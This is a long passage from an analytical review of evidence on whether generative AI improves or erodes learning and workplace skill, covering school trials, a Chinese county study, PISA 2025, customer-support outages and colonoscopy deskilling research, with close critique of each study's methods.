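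In a trial in Edo State, Nigeria, secondary school students came to a computer session after school twice a week for six weeks, and teachers guided them through exercises with ChatGPT. According to the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, they scored about 0.3 SD higher overall than the control group, and 0.24 SD higher in English. Using a similar conversion, the World Bank equates these gains to 1.5 to 2 years of learning. The students averaged 13 hours of sessions, so part of the gain may come from extra hours with a teacher. The World Bank says it can't isolate the chatbot's effect from the rest of the programme. Giving the control group the same sessions without ChatGPT would have made that possible. Students who came to more sessions gained more, but they chose how often to come, and keen students would probably have learned more anyway.

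### Encouragement, guidance and two subjects

In Chile, the economist Sebastian Gallegos ran an encouragement trial with students of econometrics (statistics for economists) at a selective university. All of them could use an AI assistant built for the course, but only a randomly chosen group got three emails introducing it before the midterm exam. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports that these students used the assistant more but did no better on the exam.

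Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly sent some students three emails on how to use the assistant, with prompts asking it to act as a tutor, set practice questions and look for mistakes in their reasoning. Their scores rose by 0.22 SD, mainly on open questions, and more of them used the assistant for step-by-step tutoring. This is encouraging for universities, since emails cost almost nothing. But advice to practise and check one's assumptions could also help students who never open the assistant. That wouldn't change the measured effect of sending the emails, but the larger effect that J-PAL suggests for students who followed the guidance assumes the emails work only through use of the assistant. Written advice had no detectable effect on the Esperanto students at Nottingham, though they had minutes rather than weeks to apply it.

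OpenAI tested study mode, its guided version of ChatGPT, on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Two groups had slightly different versions of study mode, and a control group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports intention-to-treat effects. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. OpenAI could not detect a difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

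If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly ±0.24 SD, so the neuroscience result is consistent with either a useful gain or none. The microeconomics figure is hard to compare with results from other trials because OpenAI gives it as a percentage, not in SDs. A control group with ordinary ChatGPT would also have been more relevant to most students, who could use it anyway.

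Universities have had better results when instructors designed the AI themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes that got such tools with control classes, based on how much each class's exam results had changed from earlier terms. Students mostly sat the exams on paper under supervision, and the tools raised scores by 0.32 SD (range 0.06 to 0.59). This is strong evidence that AI can raise unassisted skill in real courses, though the trial covered only tools that instructors had fitted to their courses.

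### The Bocconi trial measured only assisted work

In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI assigned 1,053 first-year Bocconi students to short training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words on how the university could sell more merchandise to its alumni. Master's students marked the answers from 1 to 5.

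ChatGPT raised the mark by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 in the control group. Training didn't raise it, but with or without ChatGPT, trained students more often explained why their ideas would work and how they might fail. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill they have learned even when they could leave the work to AI. One session is weak evidence for that, especially since the researchers had just told the trained students to use the method.

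In the trial, students who used ChatGPT wrote their only answer with it open and took no test without AI, so the measured effect is a gain in assisted performance. Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the students learned anything or merely obtained better text.

Their sample of 1,053 students was also less informative than its size suggests, because they randomized 13 whole classes rather than individual students. In the trial's registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Asirvatham (2025) calculated the power as if 800 students had been randomized individually, which gave a smallest detectable effect of 0.20 SD. If a tenth of the variation lay between classes, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.53 SD. The classes probably differed less than that, because the university had assigned students to them without regard to ability. This matters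 little for the ChatGPT effect, which is large, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of training.

### Estonia's trial

AI Leap's evaluation, the most ambitious of these, is a randomized trial covering nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The University of Tartu is running it with Stanford University and OpenAI. According to the government-innovation network Apolitical, the team will combine standardized tests with students' chat logs and track motivation, persistence and self-regulation. The trial could show whether students learn less or give up sooner, two outcomes that most trials don't measure together.

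The app under study is a version of ChatGPT meant to make students do the thinking. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for. Ten schools tried it from October to December 2025, and every upper secondary school got access in late January 2026.

This national coverage is fair to students, but once every school has the app, researchers cannot keep a control group without it. They can still randomize versions of the app or guidance on using it. Apolitical does not report what the team randomizes, which affects how small an effect the study can detect. If the researchers could assign 20,000 students individually, they could detect an effect of 0.04 SD. If they had to assign all 154 schools as whole units, and a tenth of the variation lay between schools, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.15 SD.

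Low use would dilute any effect. By March 2026, 7,700 of about 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, or about a fifth of all students. If weekly use changed scores by 0.10 SD and occasional use did nothing, the average effect of the offer would be only 0.02 SD, too small to detect even in a trial that assigned students individually. Use has probably grown since, but unevenly. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews in five schools, and some of those schools did not know how to create accounts.

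Apolitical expected results later in 2026. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education*, a newsletter from the start of the school year, describes a meeting at which the Tartu team presented the study, but it includes no findings.

### How Malta could separate the course from the access

Malta's programme is hard to evaluate because residents must finish an AI course before they get a free subscription. If subscribers were better than non-subscribers at spotting false claims a year later, the difference could come from the AI, from the two-hour course, or from the fact that people who finish courses tend to be better informed to begin with.

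The government could send invitations to a random sample of residents. This would remove the bias from who chooses to sign up, but it would measure the combined effect of the course and the subscription, because residents have to take the course first. The effect would also be too small to detect. About 6% of residents had finished the course by November. If letters raised that to 11%, and the programme changed participants' skills by 0.10 SD, the letters would change the average by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 SD. Detecting that would take about 630,000 people in each group, more than the population of Malta.

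Randomizing start dates among people who have finished the course would work much better. Both groups would have had the same course, so the difference between those who get a subscription immediately and those who get it six months later would be the effect of access alone. If 80% of the first group used a premium assistant, against 30% of those waiting, a 0.10 SD effect of using one would appear as a 0.05 SD difference between the groups. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people in each group, or about two in five of the 32,000 who had finished by November.

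To measure the effect of the course as well, Malta would have to give some people the subscription before they take the course. With four groups (course now, subscription now, both now, both later), it could also learn whether the course changes what people get out of the AI, which is the reason for requiring it. Detecting that change takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of the course or the subscription alone, so Malta may have too few people to detect it.

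The earliest free subscriptions also end around May 2027, after one year. If the government extended a random half of the subscriptions for six months and then tested everyone with no AI allowed, it would learn how losing a premium assistant affects people who have had one for a year. Many would fall back on a free version, so the test would measure the effect of losing the better tool, not of losing AI altogether.

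## Judging adoption that was not randomized

Outside such trials, people choose whether to use AI, often for reasons that also affect how well they do at school or work. Simply comparing users with people who never started is therefore misleading, but researchers can do better if they have records of the users from before they started using AI.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among people who adopted AI with the change among people who did not. Suppose pupils who start using AI in January average 70 points in December and 62 in June, while pupils who never use it go from 66 to 65. The estimated effect is the adopters' change minus the other pupils' change:

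(62 − 70) − (65 − 66) = −7 points

The June scores alone would show a gap of only 3 points, because the adopters started 4 points ahead.

Comparing changes removes any difference between the groups that stays constant, such as talent or parents' education. The method assumes "parallel trends", meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, so the adopters would also have lost 1 point. But the adopters may have turned to AI in January because they had begun to fall behind, and would have lost 5 points anyway. AI would then account for only 3 points of their loss. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before January, and the assumption is more believable if they did, but they can't check what would have happened afterwards without AI.

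### 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) applied this method to nine secondary schools in one county in central China. It used 30 months of results for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, between September 2022 and June 2025. In late June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils whether they had started using generative AI and, if so, when. About 80% said they had. The bureau also supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams, which measure unassisted skill, and records from a homework platform that logs when a pupil opens and submits each assignment.

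Pupils who adopted AI had almost the same homework and exam marks beforehand as pupils who never used it. After adoption, the two groups' marks diverged sharply.

| Measure | Change after adopting AI | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | From 64 to about 45 minutes | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | Two years or more |
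| College entrance exam | −18% | Two years or more |

The percentages are relative to the average mark of pupils not using AI, so a typical pupil who used it fell from 100 to 80 on the monthly exams. The loss grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils needed time to learn how to hand their homework over to AI, and that gaps in their knowledge accumulated.

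Pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. That pattern is consistent with a causal effect, although pupils chose their own hours. The strongest third of pupils lost more than the weakest third (24% versus 16%), and younger pupils lost more than older ones.

### A loss of 1.4 SD

The fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the bottom 8%. Very little that schools do has an effect that large. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* points out that the gain in the Nigerian trial of AI tutoring was less than a quarter as large.

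Strömberg and colleagues attribute part of the effect's size to averaging marks across subjects. A pupil's average over seven to nine subjects varies less than the mark in any one subject, because a bad result in history can offset a good one in physics. The SD is 14.7 points for the monthly average and 26.2 for mathematics alone. The loss in mathematics was 22 points, or 0.84 SD, which is the fairer figure to compare with trials that tested one subject.

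Even so, 0.84 SD is more than four times the 0.19 SD that the Turkish pupils lost with GPT Base. Strömberg and colleagues stress that the two studies agree in percentage terms, since the Turkish loss was 17%. But a percentage loss depends on how hard the test is, and the Turkish average was so low that 17% was only about 5 points, on a test where scores varied widely. The Chinese pupils had used AI for months and the Turkish pupils for only four sessions, which could account for some of the difference in SDs.

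The loss also looks large given that AI saved pupils only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework teaches more per hour than most study, because pupils have to recall what they learned, and that pupils who outsource weekend homework probably outsource weekday exercises too. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had no data to test the second.

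The results by subject are harder to explain. Pupils reported using AI most in mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30–40% reported using it in each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses, averaging 27%, were in social sciences such as politics and geography. If AI harmed only the pupils who used it in a subject, the whole loss came from at most half of the adopters, and the loss per user must have been more than half of the average mark. Pupils may have under-reported their use, or losses in some subjects may have spread to others through weaker reading or concentration. Or some adopters may have been losing interest in school generally.

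### Start dates from memory

The method depends on knowing when each pupil started using AI, and pupils gave that date from memory, up to nearly three years later. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their AI app, but nobody knows how many did.

Strömberg and colleagues argue that errors in the reported start dates would be visible, because pupils who had started earlier than they said would have seen their marks begin to fall before the reported date. This is a strong check, because if one adopter in ten had really started six months earlier, the adopters' average just before the reported date would have been about 2 points too low. It was about 0.2 points above the other group's. Reported dates that were too early would only make the loss appear slower than it was.

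The check is less reliable if pupils date the start of their AI use from when their marks began to fall, because marks would then show a clean break at the reported date whatever caused the decline.

The earliest dates are also implausible. The study includes pupils who said they started using generative AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before the launch of Doubao, one of the most popular assistants in the survey. ChatGPT was also banned in mainland China. These pupils may have misremembered, or counted an older homework app as generative AI. If they started later, their marks should have fallen later too, but the estimates show a loss of about 25% by early 2023.

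Doubts about early start dates matter most for the entrance exams. The figures of 18% and 24% come from pupils with two years of use, who said they had started by June 2023. Few pupils used AI then, so this group is small and its dates are the least believable. Most adopters started after September 2024, so these doubts have little bearing on their monthly exam results.

### One entrance exam per pupil

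Another weakness of the entrance exams is that pupils sit them at the end of a school stage, so there is no earlier result on the same exam to compare with. Strömberg and colleagues tried two substitutes. When they adjusted for an earlier exam mark, AI users scored 5–6% below non-users on both exams. When they used the last monthly exam before adoption as the baseline, the average loss was 7%. The second estimate combines monthly and entrance exams as if they were the same kind of exam, and the researchers couldn't test whether users' and non-users' scores had followed parallel trends before adoption.

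These averages are much smaller than 18% and 24% because many users had started only recently. The entrance exams cover several years of material, so a pupil who began using AI in January 2025 would have lost learning from only the last few months. It is therefore sensible to expect the loss to build up slowly. But the researchers compared pupils who had used AI for different lengths of time by June 2025, rather than following the same pupils over time, and the earlier adopters may have differed in other ways. Among users, for example, the strongest third had started two to three months earlier than the weakest third.

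### Other events in a pupil's life

Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, raises the possibility that some other event both lowered pupils' marks and led them to use AI. In parts of China, many parents leave to work elsewhere, and their children's marks drop sharply. If those children also turned to AI for help, the method's estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of their parents' absence.

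In the study, only five pupils who were not using AI had falls of more than 20% over six months. Most pupils whose parents left in 2022 and 2023 would still have been non-users, so if such events often caused falls that large, there would have been more than five. Family events are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole loss, though smaller setbacks could explain some of it. If starting to use AI typically coincided with a setback that caused a 5-point loss, the true effect would be 15 points instead of 20. Demombynes expects that such events played a very minor part, and calls the study careful and rigorous.

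Classmates' AI use could also have affected non-users, for example if teachers set easier exams as marks fell. Strömberg and colleagues found no link between non-users' marks and the share of their class using AI. On county-wide exams, where pupils in different schools answered the same questions, the loss was 23%. The researchers also tried several other statistical models, which again gave a loss of about 20%, but those models all assume parallel trends, so their agreement can't confirm that assumption.

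It is also odd that schools did not react to such a large loss. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024, but by 9.9% by June 2025. They suggest that teachers missed the decline because each sees only one subject, where a big drop by one pupil is fairly common. That explains why a teacher might overlook one pupil, but by 2025 most pupils in a class of 50 to 60 had adopted AI, and many would have been slipping in the same months.

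The study is probably right that there is a loss, because the Turkish trial also found one among pupils randomly assigned an ordinary chatbot. The size of the loss is much less certain, so a ministry elsewhere should not plan around 20%.

### Pupils who kept up their homework time

Strömberg and colleagues classify AI users as outsourcing their homework if they finish an assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any pupil without AI. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished that fast. They got high homework marks, about what the chatbots would have earned, and very low exam marks.

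The other 19% spent 50 to 65 minutes. Their homework marks were higher than those of non-users who took equally long, which suggests that they were using AI, but their exam marks were about the same. This does not necessarily mean that AI does no harm to pupils who keep working.

The comparison can't establish that spending longer on homework prevents the loss, because pupils chose how long to work after they had started using AI. Those who kept spending as long may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with the tool. Their marks may also have fallen slightly. Before AI, their exam marks were about average, whereas non-users who take 50 to 65 minutes probably score slightly below average, since non-users average 64 minutes and marks rise with time spent. If so, pupils who now only match those non-users have had a small loss. The researchers warn that forcing everyone to spend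 longer on homework might not restore what pupils have lost, especially if they don't know how to use AI to learn.

### Word problems and graph problems

Researchers can avoid recalled dates by comparing tasks instead of people. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds, but it is much harder to hand over a problem that requires reading a graph and moving parts of it on the screen. If AI changed how students study, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release.

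Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI unsupervised. Before the release, the older students' relative time on word problems had been rising slightly, so the earlier trend can't explain the fall.

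More than 400 American colleges use a test on the same platform to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. The time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 11.6% at home but did not change under supervision. This is good evidence that students were using AI rather than simply getting faster at word problems.

To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at test questions the platform assigned at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% at home. If 60% of students had answered correctly before ChatGPT, these changes would bring that share to about 53% under supervision and 74% at home.

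The rise at home almost certainly reflects students using AI during the test. The fall under supervision is more relevant to dependence, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the 95% range runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could have pushed the two results in opposite directions, but two separate causes could have done so if students cheated at home while weaker reading made word problems harder for everyone. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests, reports that its members' average reading score fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, with about half of the drop coming before ChatGPT. However, results on the two types of problem moved in parallel in the supervised tests before ChatGPT, which counts against this explanation, although those data go back only to mid-2020.

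The study-time records and the placement tests also cover different students, so nobody can check whether a particular student who copied homework later failed a test question. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

### Competitive programmers

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) compares the performance of unusually skilled programmers with and without supervision. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for a rating, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so anyone can use AI in them. Some of the users also competed in person and without AI in two international contests, one for university teams and one for school pupils.

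The website does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from practice habits. Someone who submits AI-written code would tend to solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Among the 5,283 users with no link to the supervised contests, those who fit this pattern one SD more strongly gained 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a small difference of about 6% of the average gain. Among the 1,407 users who had taken part in the contests, the pattern had no clear relationship with ratings.

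The result in the university contest was in the opposite direction. Among contestants who started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose habits had shifted further towards the AI-style pattern were in teams that solved slightly more problems. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. With 80 results from 67 people, this association fell just short of statistical significance.

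Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which ban AI, screened out people who had let AI do their practice and left those who had used it alongside their own effort. If so, we can't infer from the finalists how AI affects programmers in general. AI could have weakened nine programmers in ten, and heavier use could still go with better results among the finalists, because the weakened programmers would not have qualified.

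All of this assumes that the habits are a sign of AI use, which is doubtful. Newer and older users' practice habits were already changing in different ways before ChatGPT, so the parallel-trends assumption fails. The differences between the two groups were also largest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to give a correct first answer. Yao therefore describes the change in habits without attributing it to AI. Contest participants were also more likely than other users to stop practising regularly and drop out of the comparison. When Yao loosened the activity requirement to keep more of them, a stronger AI-style pattern was associated with smaller rating gains among contest participants too.

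### One test of 15-year-olds

PISA 2025, whose results came out in September 2026, tested more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies and asked how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. It is a cross-section, which measures many people once at about the same time, so it can't show how a pupil's score changed after they started using AI. The results, from the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* and its summary, depend heavily on what pupils used AI for.

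| Use of AI for schoolwork | Average science score, compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| To summarize texts, do preliminary research or draft assignments | About 20 points lower |
| "To help me learn", about once or twice a week | Similar |
| "To help me learn", almost daily, or twice a month at most | Lower |

Twenty points is roughly a year of schooling. For summarizing and research, pupils who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than rare or daily users but worse than non-users. These figures are averages across OECD countries, where 46% of pupils use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

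When the OECD compared scores by how often pupils used AI, it adjusted only for their socio-economic status. Family background can't explain why non-users did better, because pupils who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes. But the OECD couldn't adjust for how good pupils were at science before they started using AI, because PISA tested each of them only once.

Differences in earlier ability could easily explain the whole gap. Schleicher (2026) notes in the commentary accompanying *PISA 2025* that struggling pupils may be more likely to rely on AI. A weak reader may need a summary to get through an assigned text that a stronger reader can easily read without one.

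Suppose half of pupils are strong and score 520, the other half are weak and score 440, and AI has no effect on anyone's score. If a quarter of the strong pupils and half of the weak ones use AI, users average 467 and non-users 488, a gap of 21 points. In practice, AI may well have lowered some pupils' scores, but the PISA gap would look the same whether or not it had.

The gap also changes direction between countries. According to Schleicher, pupils who regularly used AI to draft assignments scored 29 points lower than other pupils in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. AI might help pupils in some school systems and harm them in others, or struggling pupils might use it more in Canada while keen ones use it more in Thailand.

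The same caution applies to the report's most hopeful result. Pupils who frequently used AI to learn, and who had to judge the quality of AI-generated information in lessons, scored slightly higher than non-users. Richer pupils were more likely to get such lessons. After accounting for the background of pupils and schools, the OECD found no link on average between the lessons and science scores.

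## Gaining and losing skill at work

The Chinese schools tested every pupil each month without AI, so researchers had marks to compare. Hardly any employers test staff on the job they already do. Employers do keep daily records, such as chats closed, invoices processed or growths found in scans, but once staff have AI, these records measure how well they work with it. Adults also have more skill to lose than most pupils, so deskilling is a bigger risk at work than at school.

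An employer could switch AI off for a random half of the staff for a month and compare their work with that of people who never had it. That would reduce output, and in a hospital a patient could miss an early diagnosis, so few employers will do it. Researchers have mostly relied on occasions when AI was unavailable for other reasons, such as a software crash or a medical trial that turned the AI off on certain days.

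### A customer-support tool that sometimes crashed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies. Its makers had trained it on the company's past chats, marking those from top performers. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

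The assistant reached agents in stages, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The share of an average team with the assistant rose from 5% in October to about 70% in January. Agents had to attend a three-hour online session before using it, only two trainers ran these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Timing therefore depended largely on scheduling, which makes a difference-in-differences estimate more believable here than for pupils, who may turn to AI because they are struggling. Managers did choose who attended each session, but the estimated gain was at least as large when based on the team's start date instead of the agent's own.

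With the AI assistant, customer service agents solved 15% more problems per hour. The weakest fifth gained 36%, the strongest fifth gained nothing, and agents with more than a year in the job saw no effect. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Among the strongest agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves.

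*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment in Alibaba's customer service, similarly found that customer ratings rose most for the agents with the lowest earlier ratings and fell for those with the highest. Randomization makes this good evidence that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong agents while they have it, but the experiment did not test what they could do without it.

The American company's assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. During such outages, agents' chats were about 15–25% shorter than before they had the assistant. If the agents had become dependent, the chats should have been longer. Agents who had used the assistant for three months were much faster during outages than before they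 had it, but those who had used it for only a month were not.

Ordinary practice could also have made agents faster over three months. But agents who had mostly ignored the AI assistant's suggestions were no faster during outages, despite their practice, while those who had followed the suggestions closely kept their speed. This suggests that people learned from the suggestions, perhaps because they saw at once how customers responded to unfamiliar phrases or questions. However, agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, and fast learners may be more willing to try new things.

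The gain during outages is suspiciously large. The assistant shortened chats by only 10–15% on ordinary days, and it is hard to see why losing a helpful tool would speed people up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their outage estimates are noisy and that customers may have brought different problems during outages. The study also had no record of whether agents solved the problem in each chat, so a short chat could be one in which the customer gave up. Agents who had logged in before a crash sometimes kept their suggestions, and because the study identified outages by period, some of the chats it counted as outage chats may have had AI help.

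The outages are therefore modest evidence that novices kept some of what they gained, and stronger evidence against a large loss of skill. The assistant only suggested lines while a human agent ran the conversation. Agents would get much less practice if the assistant ran the whole conversation.

### Outages and bans as withdrawal tests

The main advantage of an outage over a survey or a usage record is that workers don't choose when it happens. It also tests them on real work. But a fall in output during an outage doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost a skill, just as the gap between the report writer's two scores doesn't. Researchers also need a record of people's work from before they got AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues had, and preferably a record of similar people who never got it.

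Outages are also very short. An agent who handles 2.4 chats an hour gets through about seven in a three-hour outage. If chat lengths have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the margin of error on that agent's average is plus or minus 22 minutes, about half the length of a typical chat. Researchers can therefore use an outage to study hundreds of agents together, but they learn almost nothing about any one agent. They also can't tell whether people would recover their skill within a week. In many office jobs, people could put off the hard work until the tool came back.

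The cause of an outage can also distort the result. A failure at a cloud provider may also take down the customer database, and staff would be slower without it even if their skills were intact. Systems are also more likely to crash during busy hours, when the customers are different and the staff are more tired.

A temporary ban can last long enough for people to get over their first annoyance. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. But a ban affects everyone in a country at once, so the comparison group has to come from abroad, where other things may be changing. People can also evade a ban with software that hides their location, or switch to another company's assistant. Now that several good assistants are available, a ban on one would mainly show how easily people switch.

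### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen and, as part of a randomized trial, used it on some dates and not on others. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas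 in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The trial randomized AI use by date, which allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI after the system arrived. But to measure lost skill, Budzyń and colleagues had to compare the months before the system arrived with the months after, and that comparison was not randomized. No group of doctors worked without AI throughout, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop.

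The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors find adenomas more often in men and in older people, so the first change would tend to raise the detection rate and the second to lower it. These changes probably don't explain the drop, because the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27% before adjusting for them and 31% after. But the adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from older ones, and the centres had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations.

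Workload is a more serious concern. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The real increase was probably bigger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change.

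It would have helped here to have a record of withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of this record among critics' main objections. But even if the record had shown shorter inspections, doctors might have hurried because of a crowded schedule or because AI had made them less careful.

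The detection rate on days with AI suggests a cause that affected every examination. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that the rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, even though AI raised detection by an average of 8 points in 20 randomized trials. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that they did worse even with AI, or something else, such as workload, lowered detection on all days.

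If the drop does reflect lost skill, many of those trials may also overstate AI's benefit, because they compare the same doctors with and without it. In the Polish centres, such a comparison shows AI raising detection by 3 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, although detection with AI was 3 points lower than before the centres adopted it.

### Which growths the doctors missed

Margondai and colleagues find real skill loss hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, which did not fall significantly. Their objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop nearly matches the proportional drop in the detection rate, but it was not statistically significant because the number varies a great deal between patients.

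The other outcome gives more support to the critics. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, per examination before AI and 0.063 after. The whole comparison included only about 90 of them, so a drop in detection of up to about half is still within the margin of error. Any drop seems to have affected mainly small growths, which are easier to overlook and less dangerous.

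The drop also happened quickly. Over the three months, the doctors did 734 examinations with AI that the study counted, or about 39 each. Thirty-nine examinations seem unlikely to erase an ability that took more than 2,000 to build. More likely, the doctors searched less carefully once they were used to AI pointing things out. Other researchers have found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on. A lapse in attention would still harm patients on days without AI, but it might soon disappear once the doctors knew they were working without help.

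In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with proper control conditions.

### Later tests of the Polish result

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory examination of the tissue.

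Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors' rates changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 2, which only just excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because those who did the most examinations in the last phase had found more polyps from the start. After adjusting for this, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change.

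*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no clear change.

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI, before and after |
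|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days between AI days | 28.4% → 22.4% (adenomas) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After AI was removed | 28.3% → 27.2% (polyps of 5 mm or more) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After AI was removed | 31.9% → 36.3% (polyps of 5 mm or more) |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 of mixed ability | In other rooms during the same years | No decline (adenomas) |

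Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill was temporary. The Polish study tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian trial tested its doctors after AI had been removed, so their skill may have returned with practice. If it returned within the first 20 examinations, the average over a hundred or more would hardly show the dip. But the Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, worked with and without AI in the same period, and they did not get worse, so timing alone can't explain why the studies' results differ.

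The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss for two other reasons. It excluded polyps under 5 mm, the growths that Polish doctors most plausibly overlooked. AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it. Some doctors found its sounds and false alarms annoying, and those who mostly ignored it had little chance to become dependent on it.

In the Japanese study, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this mainly to differences between the patients that the study did not measure. If the patients examined without AI were sicker, they would also have had more adenomas to find, which could hide a fall in the doctors' skill.

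The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weaker than when only the Polish result existed. Other centres could settle the question by installing AI on randomly chosen dates, recording withdrawal times, and comparing doctors' results on days without AI with results at centres still waiting to install it.

### German apprentices beyond their training

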